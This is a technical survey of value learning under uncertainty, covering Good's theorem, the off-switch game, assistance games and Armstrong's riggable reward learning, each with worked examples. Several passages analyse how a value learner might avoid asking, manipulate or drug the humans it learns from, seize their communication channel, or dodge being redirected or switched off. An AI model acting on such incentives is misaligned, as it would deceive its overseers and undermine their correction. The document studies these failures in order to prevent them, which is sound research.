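The result is easier to see on a graph of Alice's best expected utility against $p$, her probability for $u_1$. Her best expected utility is the largest of $10p$, $10(1-p)$ and 6. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, it falls from 10 to 6 at $p = 0.4$, stays flat until $p = 0.6$, and then climbs back to 10. Evidence may move $p$ up or down from 0.5, but the average of its possible new values is still 0.5. Because the graph is convex, her expected utility after seeing the evidence is, on average, at least 6. Evidence too weak to move $p$ out of the flat stretch has no value to her,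 because her best expected utility stays at 6.

In this proof, Alice values the signal only because she expects to choose better after seeing it, not because she is rewarded for learning. Designers could build an agent that gets a bonus for every bit of uncertainty it removes, but that agent would give something up even for advice that could not change its choice. Dewey's value learner needs no such bonus, because his formula treats asking as one more action, whose value comes from the histories in which the agent asks and then does better.

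The proof requires Alice to judge her future choices by the utility function she will then think likely, as Christiano's delivery robot does when it walks towards the user who may redirect it. Her later probabilities must also average out to her present ones. An agent whose learning rule breaks this condition can gain by influencing the evidence it receives.

London and Mohseni list further conditions. The agent must be dynamically consistent, meaning that it later carries out the plans it now thinks best, and its probabilities must be well behaved in a technical sense. Its acts must also not influence the facts it is unsure about. In Alice's case, asking which function is correct must not affect which one is correct. Other people's reactions can also undo the gain. Suppose a shopkeeper charges 5 points more for everything to customers who clearly know what they want. After seeing a perfect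 adviser, Alice would get 10 − 5 = 5, which is less than the 6 she could have had without the advice.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a counterpart for an agent that acts over and over. The agent moves through a finite set of states and doesn't know its reward function $R$, only the distribution it comes from. Let $V_R^\pi$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$, with later rewards discounted. Turner defines the value of reward information as

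$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_\pi V_R^\pi\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^\pi\big]$$

The left-hand term describes an agent that learns $R$ at the start and adopts the best policy for it. The right-hand term describes an agent that must choose one policy for the average reward function. The difference is never negative, because no policy can do better on a given $R$ than the best policy for that $R$. For Alice, the difference is 10 − 6 = 4.

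Turner's quantity is also an upper bound on the value of advice. Learning everything at the outset is at least as good as learning part of it or learning it late, so Alice should never pay more than 4 for any series of advisers. But proving that the quantity is not negative doesn't show how large it is, and Turner lists when it is small as an open question.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a robot that a person might want to switch off. The robot wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which gives a utility of 0.

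They begin from the equivalence behind the Alice and Bob puzzle, which assumes that the agent can never learn more about its reward function. They argue that an off switch breaks that assumption, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about what the person wants.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, gives a numerical version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once therefore has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks first, she will refuse if the booking is worth less than 0, which has a probability of 40%. Otherwise she will agree, and the booking will be worth 30 on average. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

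The 8 extra points are the most the robot should be willing to give up for this piece of moral evidence. They equal the harm it expects to avoid, which is a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average. Her answer reveals only whether the booking is good or bad for her, but that is enough for a yes-or-no decision, so learning the exact figure in advance would also be worth 8 points.

The gain depends on how much of the robot's uncertainty lies on the far side of zero.

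| Robot's belief about the booking | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern for a robot whose belief follows a bell curve. The incentive to wait grows as the curve widens and shrinks as its average moves away from zero in either direction.

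They prove that if the human decides rationally, permitting the action exactly when it is good for her, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot also gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. The theorem assumes that the robot aims only at her utility. The incentive to wait can vanish when the human makes mistakes, because her answer is then weaker evidence about the action.

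Waiting is worthwhile here because her answer depends on what she wants. Suppose the robot instead assumes that she says "no" at random 40% of the time, whatever the hotel is like. Waiting then gives a 60% chance of an average booking, worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot would do better to book without asking, which is worth 10. The veto rate is the same as before, but the value of waiting has fallen from 18 to 6. So a designer who wants a machine to consult people has to give it both uncertainty about their utility and a model in which their answers reflect that utility.

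### When a question is worth its cost

In the off-switch game, waiting carries no penalty. Real questions interrupt people and take time, so an agent has to weigh the gain from asking, $V_1 - V_0$, against a penalty $c$. If it looks only one step ahead, it should ask when $V_1 - V_0 > c$.

Suppose that phoning the traveller for approval carries a penalty of 3 points. The call raises the expected result by 8, so the robot should make it, for a net gain of 5. The robot could instead send a text, with a penalty of 1 point, that asks only whether the booking is worth more or less than 10 to her. It would make the booking if she answers "more", since the booking is then worth 35 on average, but not if she answers "less", since the average is then −15. The text therefore brings the expected result to 0.5 × 35 = 17.5, a gain of 7.5. After the penalty, the net gain is 6.5, which is 1.5 more than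 from the phone call.

The robot should then stop seeking information, even though it still doesn't know a lot about what the traveller wants. After "more", every remaining possibility is positive, so no further answer could change its decision. After "less", the booking could still be worth up to 10, and a phone call would identify the good cases. But those have a probability of only 20% and an average value of 5, so the call would add 1 point on average and subtract 3.

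An agent that looks only one step ahead can also ask too little. Alice's 60% adviser is worth nothing to her alone, but suppose she can consult two such advisers whose errors are independent. They agree 52% of the time, and when they do she becomes 69% sure of the function they name, which makes the favoured option worth about 6.9 instead of 6. Consulting both is therefore worth about 0.48 points. If Alice plans both consultations in advance, she will go ahead when they lower her score by less than 0.48 points in total. If she evaluates each one separately, she will refuse the first if it would lower her score at all, and so never reach the second.

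### How assistance games produce active learning

An assistance game extends the off-switch game from one decision and one answer to a whole course of interaction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described it as a game in which a person and an AI system share the person's goal, but the person knows the goal and the system has to learn about it by interacting with her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave one formal version. Alan Fern and others had studied a similar model under the name "hidden-goal MDPs".

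*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a person and an assistant share the same reward function. The starting state and the reward parameters $\theta$, which determine what the person wants, are drawn at random. The person's policy can depend on both the state and $\theta$, but the assistant never sees $\theta$, so its policy can't depend on it.

Once the person's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a planning problem with a hidden variable, $\theta$, and her actions are evidence about it. The assistant will therefore favour actions after which people with different goals would behave differently. Suppose a robot serves breakfast to someone who is equally likely to want tea or coffee and who politely drinks whatever it pours. The robot scores 1 each morning it pours the right drink and 0 otherwise. If it always pours tea, it expects half a point per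 morning and learns nothing. If it lets her fetch her own drink on the first morning, it scores 0 that day but sees what she prefers and can pour the right drink from then on. Over ten mornings, it scores 9 points this way, compared with an expected 5 if it always pours tea. If there were only one morning, the robot should pour, because it would have no chance to use what it learned.

This robot learns by leaving the choice to her, without asking any questions, and nobody programmed it to do so. Shah makes the same point in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* about a robot that studies a room people have been living in. The room is already arranged roughly as they like it, so it contains clues to their preferences. Shah writes that when the robot has to maximise a reward function that only the human knows, learning from these clues arises as instrumentally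 useful behaviour.

The person also has a motive to inform the robot. *Post mortem ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* explains that she may act in an informative way instead of the way that looks best at that moment. The robot has an incentive to take actions that let her inform it.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah et al., 2020) explains the advantages of the combined design over a system with two separate modules, one that works out what people want and one that acts on the result. An assistance agent does both jobs with a single policy, so its plans can take account of what it expects to learn later. It can start work before it knows the goal, and it can ask only questions that are relevant to its choices.

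Suppose a robot has to paint a room by 2 p.m. for someone who is out until noon. She is equally likely to want blue or green. The right colour scores 10, the wrong one scores 0, and each hour of lateness subtracts 1. Preparing the walls takes three hours and painting takes two. If the robot starts at 9 a.m. and guesses the colour, its expected score is 5. If it waits to learn the colour before starting, it begins at noon, finishes at 5 p.m., and scores 10 − 3 = 7. But the walls need the same preparation for either colour, so a robot that can plan around a future answer prepares them in the morning, asks at noon, and finishes on time with the full 10. Turner studies a related game in which the human communicates the objective only later and the machine has to act sensibly in the meantime.

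By waiting, the robot also learns which questions matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance of old wallpaper under the paint, and that knowing whether she wants it saved would be worth 4 points if it is there. Asking annoys her, which subtracts 1 point. Asking at the start has an expected value of 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6, so the robot shouldn't ask then. If it asks only on finding wallpaper, the expected value is 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3. A system that has to finish learning before it acts must either ask before it knows whether there is wallpaper or not ask at all.

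Asking selectively saves more questions when there are more things a person might want. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier assistance games used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about $10^{400}$ possibilities. If all of them were equally likely, an assistant would need roughly 1,300 yes-or-no questions to identify the right one, which is more than anyone would answer. An assistant that asks only when the answer would change its next step may need very few.

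Computing the best policy is hard because the assistant has to plan over everything it might learn. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues claim the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the assistance game, in which the human sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

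All these models assume that the person has a fixed goal and knows what it is, so the machine is the only one learning values. The post-mortem calls this assumption very weird, since people don't know their own reward functions. It describes a 2017 project that set out to study a robot helping someone who was still learning her own reward function.

### Refining one's own values

London and Mohseni prove a result about people in that position that also applies to institutions and machines. In their leading example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. Each sees two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. After some thought, they notice that there are several ways to divide it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so giving each the part they want suits both better than a generic split.

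An agent starts with a coarse act $A$, which it values at $U_0(A)$. Refining the act means distinguishing two ways of doing it, which turn out to have utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$. (In this subsection $u_1$ and $u_2$ are numbers, not Alice's candidate functions.) Let $q$ be the probability that the agent does $A$ the first way, given that it does $A$. The agent doesn't know the results of refining beforehand, but it assigns probabilities to them.

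Their theorem needs two assumptions. The refinement reflection principle requires the agent's present valuation to equal the valuation it expects to have after more careful thought:

$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\big]$$

The refinement uncertainty assumption requires a nonzero probability that $u_1$ and $u_2$ differ. If both assumptions hold for the act the agent currently prefers, and thinking itself doesn't lower utility, then refining the act before choosing has strictly positive expected utility.

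The proof is that after refining, the agent can pick the better of the two versions, so it gets at least the larger of $u_1$ and $u_2$. Whenever they differ, the larger exceeds their weighted average, which is expected to equal the act's present value by the reflection principle.

Alice values her compromise C at 6. Suppose she expects to discover that one way of doing C is worth 8 and the other 4, but can't yet tell which is which. She gets 6 on average if she picks without thinking, and 8 if she thinks first. Thinking can help even when it may bring bad news. Suppose instead that the two versions will turn out to be worth either 9 and 7 or 5 and 3, with equal probability. Half the time she will be disappointed in C, but if she thinks first and picks the better version, she expects (9 + 5)/2 = 7, which is still more than 6.

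The reflection principle is the easier assumption to doubt. Someone may value a holiday at 6 while suspecting that he would value it less after an hour's thought. London and Mohseni would have him lower his valuation now. That is reasonable if the thought would improve his judgement, but much less so if he expects a skilled salesman to talk him out of the holiday. So the principle suits changes of mind that the agent would trust, and London and Mohseni acknowledge that philosophers still dispute principles of this type.

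Refinement uncertainty looks like a much weaker assumption, since most acts can be done in better and worse ways. But the agent gains only if it also controls which version happens. Alice may realise that her holiday could be in a quiet hotel or a noisy one, but she gains nothing if the travel agency picks the hotel. The model meets this condition by treating the refined versions as acts that the agent can choose between.

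London and Mohseni distinguish their subject from learning a fixed hidden utility function. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot modelled uncertainty about one's values as that kind of learning in the 1970s, with an agent that estimates an unknown value parameter from evidence. Alice's original problem has the same form, since her options stay the same while she learns which utility function is correct. Good's theorem gives her a reason to give something up to learn the answer. Refinement gives her no such reason if her options can't be divided any further.

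The reverse case is a bigger problem for using the new theorem in the dispute about Alice and Bob. Bob has one settled utility function, but he may never have noticed that C can be done in two ways. If so, he satisfies both assumptions and should stop to think, just as Alice should. The theorem therefore supports reflection by any agent that hasn't examined all its options, whether or not it is unsure of its utility function. In the orange example, too, the arborist may have wanted the seeds all along and only just thought of asking for them. London and Mohseni maintain that such inquiry can change an agent's values, but the proof holds either way.

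Refinement offers something that Good's theorem can't when values have no common scale. Suppose someone is torn between compassion and honesty over what to tell a sick friend. Comforting him scores 8 for compassion and 3 for honesty, and speaking bluntly scores 3 and 7. To choose, she seems to need to decide how much honesty is worth in units of compassion. But comforting him covers two acts. She could tell him something true and hopeful, which scores 9 and 8, or she could lie, which scores 7 and −2. The hopeful truth beats the alternatives on both values, so she can choose it without weighing one value against the other. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of resolving a dilemma in this way, provided the agent's uncertainty leaves room for such an act.

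They also extend the result to conflicts between two people, where ordinary information can hurt because an opponent reacts to it. In a game that begins as zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, refinement by either player raises the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium, provided the players think the refined payoffs might not be exactly opposed. This condition rules out chess and poker. The result covers only the combined payoff, so the player who does the thinking may not be the one who benefits. In their bargaining result, by contrast, both parties expect to gain if they may turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing.

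Thinking takes time. If that time loses the agent a fixed number of points per refinement, the agent should continue as long as it expects the next refinement to gain at least that many. For example, if successive refinements gain 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points and each loses 0.4 in time, the agent should make three and stop, 2.3 points ahead. London and Mohseni derive this rule by assuming that the gains shrink at every step. Moral evidence can break that pattern. With Alice's two 60% advisers, the first consultation gains nothing and the second gains about half a point, so an agent in her position that considered only the next step would consult neither.

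## The case that some value learners avoid or steer what they learn

Good's theorem applies only to an agent whose present probabilities equal the average it expects of its later ones. For ordinary facts, Bayes' rule guarantees this. But a value learner's probabilities over utility functions come from whatever rule its designers wrote, and a rule that looks sensible can violate this condition. Stuart Armstrong has argued that an agent with such a rule may refuse to ask about its values, or may arrange to hear the answer it prefers.

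### Learning values and learning facts

An agent with almost any goal does better with an accurate map, so it has no reason to want a wrong one. Values are different, according to Armstrong, because an agent that is learning values already has some, and it uses those to decide what to learn next. If it can predict whether its programmer would say "yes" or "no" to a question, it can decide whether, when and whom to ask. It could wait until the programmer is tired, or ask a leading question. It could choose its examples, since people judge pulling a lever to divert a train onto one person differently from pushing someone in front of the train. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten the person, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

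*Learning values versus learning knowledge* illustrates the difference with a chocolate bar. An AI that only talks to people about chocolate bars gains by learning what they mean. But if programmers tell an AI to create chocolate bars and leave it to complete the definition, then according to the paper it will do so in whatever way makes the goal easiest, for instance by counting any two atoms as a chocolate bar. It will also keep a second, accurate concept for dealing with people.

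One commenter objected that the example was built to fail because its designer had cut the goal off from the rest of the AI's knowledge, whereas a sensible designer would let the goal improve as the knowledge did. The essay's author replied that someone has to program that connection before the AI understands any language, and that the designs people had proposed had failed. He granted that the gap might turn out to be easy to close. The disagreement is hard to settle without a case that spells out the rule connecting evidence to goals.

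### Cake or death

Armstrong's *Cake, or death!*, online by October 2012, describes an agent that gives equal probability to two utility functions. One gives a point for every cake the agent bakes for someone, and the other gives a point for every death it causes. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is better without losing any points, and the answer will settle which utility function is correct.

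If the agent doesn't ask, a cake has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths have 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent chooses the deaths.

In the naive form of the problem, the agent uses its current values to judge what it will do after hearing the programmer's answer. Half the time the programmer will say "cake", and the agent will bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5. Otherwise it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, less than the 1.5 it expects from causing the deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask. It would give up to half a point to avoid hearing the answer. Christiano's delivery robot makes the same mistake when it takes a detour to avoid the user who might redirect it.

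The error comes from a small change in the formula. A well-built agent weights each utility function $u$ by $P(C(u) \mid w)$, the probability that $u$ is correct in world $w$. The naive agent instead uses $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$, the probability given its evidence and action. This probability is 0.5 even in worlds where the programmer has answered. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

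Making the correct utility function depend on what the programmer says in each world fixes this. The agent scores its cake at 1 in a world where the programmer says "cake", and three deaths at 3 in a world where the programmer says "death". Asking is now worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

The repaired agent may still avoid asking if it can predict the answer. In the sophisticated form of the problem, it has worked out from earlier evidence that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, nobody has given an answer, so it remains evenly split between cake and death and expects 1.5 from three deaths. It therefore kills three people, even though it knows the programmer would say "cake" if asked. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability in people.

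The same rule can also make the agent greatly overvalue asking. Suppose it could make three cakes or one death, and it again knows the programmer would say "cake". Asking is worth 3 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 points of utility to hear an answer it can already predict with certainty.

### Conservation of expected ethics

An ordinary Bayesian agent can't behave like this about facts. It can expect an observation to change its mind, but it can't expect a change in a particular direction, because it would then have made the change already. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

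$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u))$$

The agent that asks without knowing the answer meets this condition, because its probability for cake is equally likely to move to 0 or 1, which average to the present 0.5. The agent that foresees the answer "cake" violates the condition, because asking is certain to move its probability from 0.5 to 1.

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* thought the sophisticated problem came from an odd idea of what a "world" is. The commenter argued that an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" should conclude that it lives in a world where cake is correct. Armstrong replied that an agent that doesn't ask is in neither of the two worlds where an answer exists. The commenter answered that a world in decision theory usually specifies what would happen under each strategy the agent might follow, including what the programmer would say if asked, and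 that the problem seems to go away on this reading.

The arithmetic supports this reply. If correctness depends on what the programmer would say, the agent knows that cake is correct whether or not it asks. Three deaths are worth 0 and one cake is worth 1, so asking makes no difference to the agent's score. The reply is good, but the designers still have to decide which of the programmer's possible answers makes a utility function correct. If the programmer would say "cake" to a neutral question and "death" to a leading one, both are facts about the world.

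### News that mixes morals and facts

Conservation of expected ethics is too weak, as Armstrong shows with an agent that can make three of one thing or one of the other. The agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option, but it will find out before it acts. With no moral evidence, it plans to make three of whatever is easy, and expects a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Suppose the agent knows that a reliable source would tell it, if it listened, that the moral option is the hard one. After listening, the agent would make one of whichever is hard and score 1, so it prefers not to listen. Its overall probability that cake is correct stays at 0.5 if it listens, because the remark applies equally to cake and death. But conditional on cakes being the easy option, listening lowers the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to 0.

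Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

An agent that meets this condition and can predict the remark already believes it, so it expects a score of 1 whether it listens or not. An agent that can't predict the remark should want to hear it, even though it might be bad news. If the source is equally likely to say "the moral option is the easy one", which would lead to a score of 3, then the expected score is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for listening and 1.5 for not listening.

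Armstrong concludes that an agent of this kind has no reason to avoid free evidence about values, facts or any mixture of them. If it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care what its values were. Designers might want to add a preference for learning values, at least while the agent is young, but he points out that the agent would then avoid anyone it expected to make it less sure of what it had learned. He also didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the strengthened condition in general, and suspected it might be too strong to be useful.

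His paper offers another design, in which the agent gains nothing and loses nothing when its values change. Let the agent have utility function $u$ and receive a signal to switch to $v$. The signal has a minute chance of failing. When it gets through, the agent's utility becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{switch}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

In the cake example, the agent expects 1.5 from its present mixed values. If the programmer says "cake", it expects 1 from its new values, and the formula subtracts that 1 and adds back 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't mind being asked to value cakes and has no motive to manipulate the programmer. But it also has no motive to ask, because if it can't predict the answer, the formula cancels the half-point gain that made asking worthwhile.

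The following table shows how much each design would give up to ask its programmer the question. A negative number means the design would give up that much to avoid asking.

| How the agent treats the answer | Answer unknown; 1 cake or 3 deaths | Known to be "cake"; 1 cake or 3 deaths | Known to be "cake"; 3 cakes or 1 death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges later choices by its present values | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
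| Updates only on an answer it hears | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Updates on what the programmer would say | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Receives compensation for any change of values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the agent that updates on what the programmer would say behaves as Good's theorem predicts. It asks when it can't foresee the answer, and it gives up nothing to hear or avoid an answer it can foresee. An observer who offered the agents only unpredictable answers couldn't distinguish this agent from the one that updates only on what it hears, although that one would manipulate its programmer in other circumstances.

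Armstrong acknowledges that the compensated agent has drawbacks. It will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its current values. If it will value gardens tomorrow but doesn't today, it will pave one over now to save a minute. It also might not protect the mechanism that lets people change its values, or might build helpers without it.

### The child who asks about a career

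In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues turned these examples into a general theory. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The agent follows a policy $\pi$, which produces a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ then gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent uses these probabilities in Dewey's formula to choose its policy. The formula allows any $\rho$, so whether the agent seeks evidence or manipulates it depends on which $\rho$ the designers choose.

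Their main example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent and treat the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the banker reward function $R_B$ gives 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives 1. Whether this rule counts as real learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

Suppose first that the parents agree, and the child thinks they are equally likely to favour either career. Asking one of them reveals a fact that was settled before the child spoke. The process is uninfluenceable, which means that the correct reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Formally, there is a distribution $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$, where $\eta$ is the rule that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

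$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses its own reward function, and it will ask the mother. This process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

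is the same whatever policy the agent follows, starting from any point in its history. In the example, the expected reward function is $R_B$ if the child asks the mother and $R_D$ if it asks the father.

A riggable process can lead the agent to accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. But it would have done better under both $R_B$ and $R_D$ by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that every riggable process would lead to one after some relabelling of its reward functions.

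A rule can be riggable even when it seems to be about finding the truth. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes an AI that meets two guards, one of whom always lies. In one version, the AI will adopt the honest guard's answer as its values once it is 99% sure which guard is honest. Suppose it is 98% sure that the red guard is honest and expects him to say "cake", but death would be much easier to bring about. According to the companion, the AI will then avoid any further evidence about the guards, or try to take control of the honest one and make him say "death". The 99% threshold gives the AI a reason to avoid evidence about an ordinary fact, namely which guard is honest.

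### Why unriggable learning is not enough

Finally, suppose that the parents' answers are independent, so that all four combinations are equally likely. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child becomes certain of $R_B$ if it asks the mother and of $R_D$ if it asks the father. If the environment alone determined the correct reward function, both would have to be correct in that environment, which is impossible. So the child's choice of parent must also help determine which one is correct.

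This can go wrong even though the child can't push the result towards banking on average, as the paper's chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But after the reversal it always wants to lose, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, ignoring draws, an agent that tries to win scores half a point on average, while one that tries to lose can expect nearly a full point, so the agent will reverse its goal.

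This is the mixed form of cake or death again. The average probability of each goal stays the same, while its probability given the coin toss switches from one extreme to the other. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested comparing this to measuring a treatment's effect. Uninfluenceability resembles requiring the effect to be zero in each individual case, and unriggability resembles requiring it to be zero on average. A drug that cures half its patients and harms the other half equally could meet the second requirement.

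Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that makes the same predictions about observations and has the same expected reward function after every complete history. The same behavior is optimal for both processes.

The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reward functions in the matching process may be ones that nobody intended. For the child with independent parents, the paper gives these:

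| What the parents would say | Correct reward function in the matching process |
|---|---|
| Both say "banker" | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ |
| They disagree | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ |
| Both say "doctor" | $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ |

If the mother says "banker", the child is in the first or second row with equal probability, and the average of the two functions is $R_B$, as required. So one can describe the child as learning a fact about its parents. But when both parents favour banking, that fact gives the child a true goal that penalises success as a doctor, so an agent can pass the mathematical test for learning and still learn about the wrong thing.

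### The counterfactual repair and the gridworld experiments

The paper also gives a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on, it learns nothing about that function by writing its own.

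In general, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$ and declare that the correct reward function is the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The agent only has to work out what would have happened if it had followed the default policy, without actually following it. This settles the question that the commenter's reply on cake or death left open, because the designers specify which way of asking gives the answer that counts.

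Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a small simulated grid. The agent starts with money one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under $R_B$, the stethoscope is worth 1 under $R_D$, and every step subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent hears a parent's answer when it first enters that parent's square. Until it has asked one of them, it gives the two reward functions equal probability.

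The paper compares a standard agent, which follows whichever parent it asks first, with a counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to walk to the mother, so that its correct career is whatever she would say. Both agents learned through Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, over 1,000 runs for each setting. The paper scores both agents by taking the mother's answer as the truth.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
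|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career with equal chances | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree, the standard agent spends four extra steps hearing an answer it could already predict. Going straight to the money, as the counterfactual agent does, would be better under both reward functions, but the standard agent counts as a banker only once it has heard its mother say so.

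When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. Asking the father would commit it to the stethoscope, for a score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it stays evenly split between the two careers, it can count half the value of the money, for an expected score of 4.9. Measured by the career that both parents favour, it receives only the penalty for one step.

With independent parents, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. He disagrees with the mother half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. When the parents agree, it scores 5.2, so its true average is 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and averages 5.0.

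The counterfactual agent's advantage here depends partly on how the experimenters scored the agents. If they had counted the father's answer as correct, the standard agent would have scored its full 5.2 in this setting. The results for the first two settings are stronger evidence, because taking the long way to the money is worse by either career's standards, and an agent that takes the money when both parents favour medicine is wrong whichever parent counts. But the agents had only 36 possible states and a learning rule that the experimenters had written to be riggable in some settings. The experiments confirm what such a rule leads to but don't show how often real designers would write one.

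The repair also requires the designers to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to work out what would have happened, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave aside. They add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting the agent's goals after switching it on will therefore find it hard to rule out manipulation with this repair.

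Even a perfectly uninfluenceable agent can manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an agent that might learn to value how much its teacher smiles, with a probability that its actions can't change. This agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling, because uninfluenceability only prevents it from affecting which reward function it learns, not from manipulating what that function measures. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws a related distinction between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs. It proposes separate design principles for each, which can be combined to prevent both.

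### Whether assistance games escape the problem

In an assistance game, the person's reward function is set before the assistant first acts. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that such games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on that hidden reward function, not on the person's feedback. In the terms above, learning in these games is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong (2016) had argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that the games don't avoid the problem. The games' formal definition includes a human who knows the reward function, but it doesn't realistically describe how that knowledge affects what the human says and does. He argued that a machine able to predict and manipulate people could force someone to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

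Christiano replied that he couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that would do this. If the machine understands that its action caused the answer, the answer isn't evidence about the person's values. If it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to think the action will change the answer. In his view, manipulation could arise only if the designers wrote the updating rule directly instead of deriving it from a model, or used a model in which the machine's actions determine the person's values. He didn't think anyone would do either.

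Jessica Taylor gave a numerical example in the same discussion. A machine assigns a 40% probability to a man liking heroin. Giving it to him is worth 5 if he does and −5 if he doesn't, and the machine's model gives an 80% chance that he will report his preference correctly, with or without the drug. Heroin then has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the machine doesn't administer it. Because it wrongly predicts that he would probably still say he disliked heroin, it has no incentive to use the drug to get a "yes".

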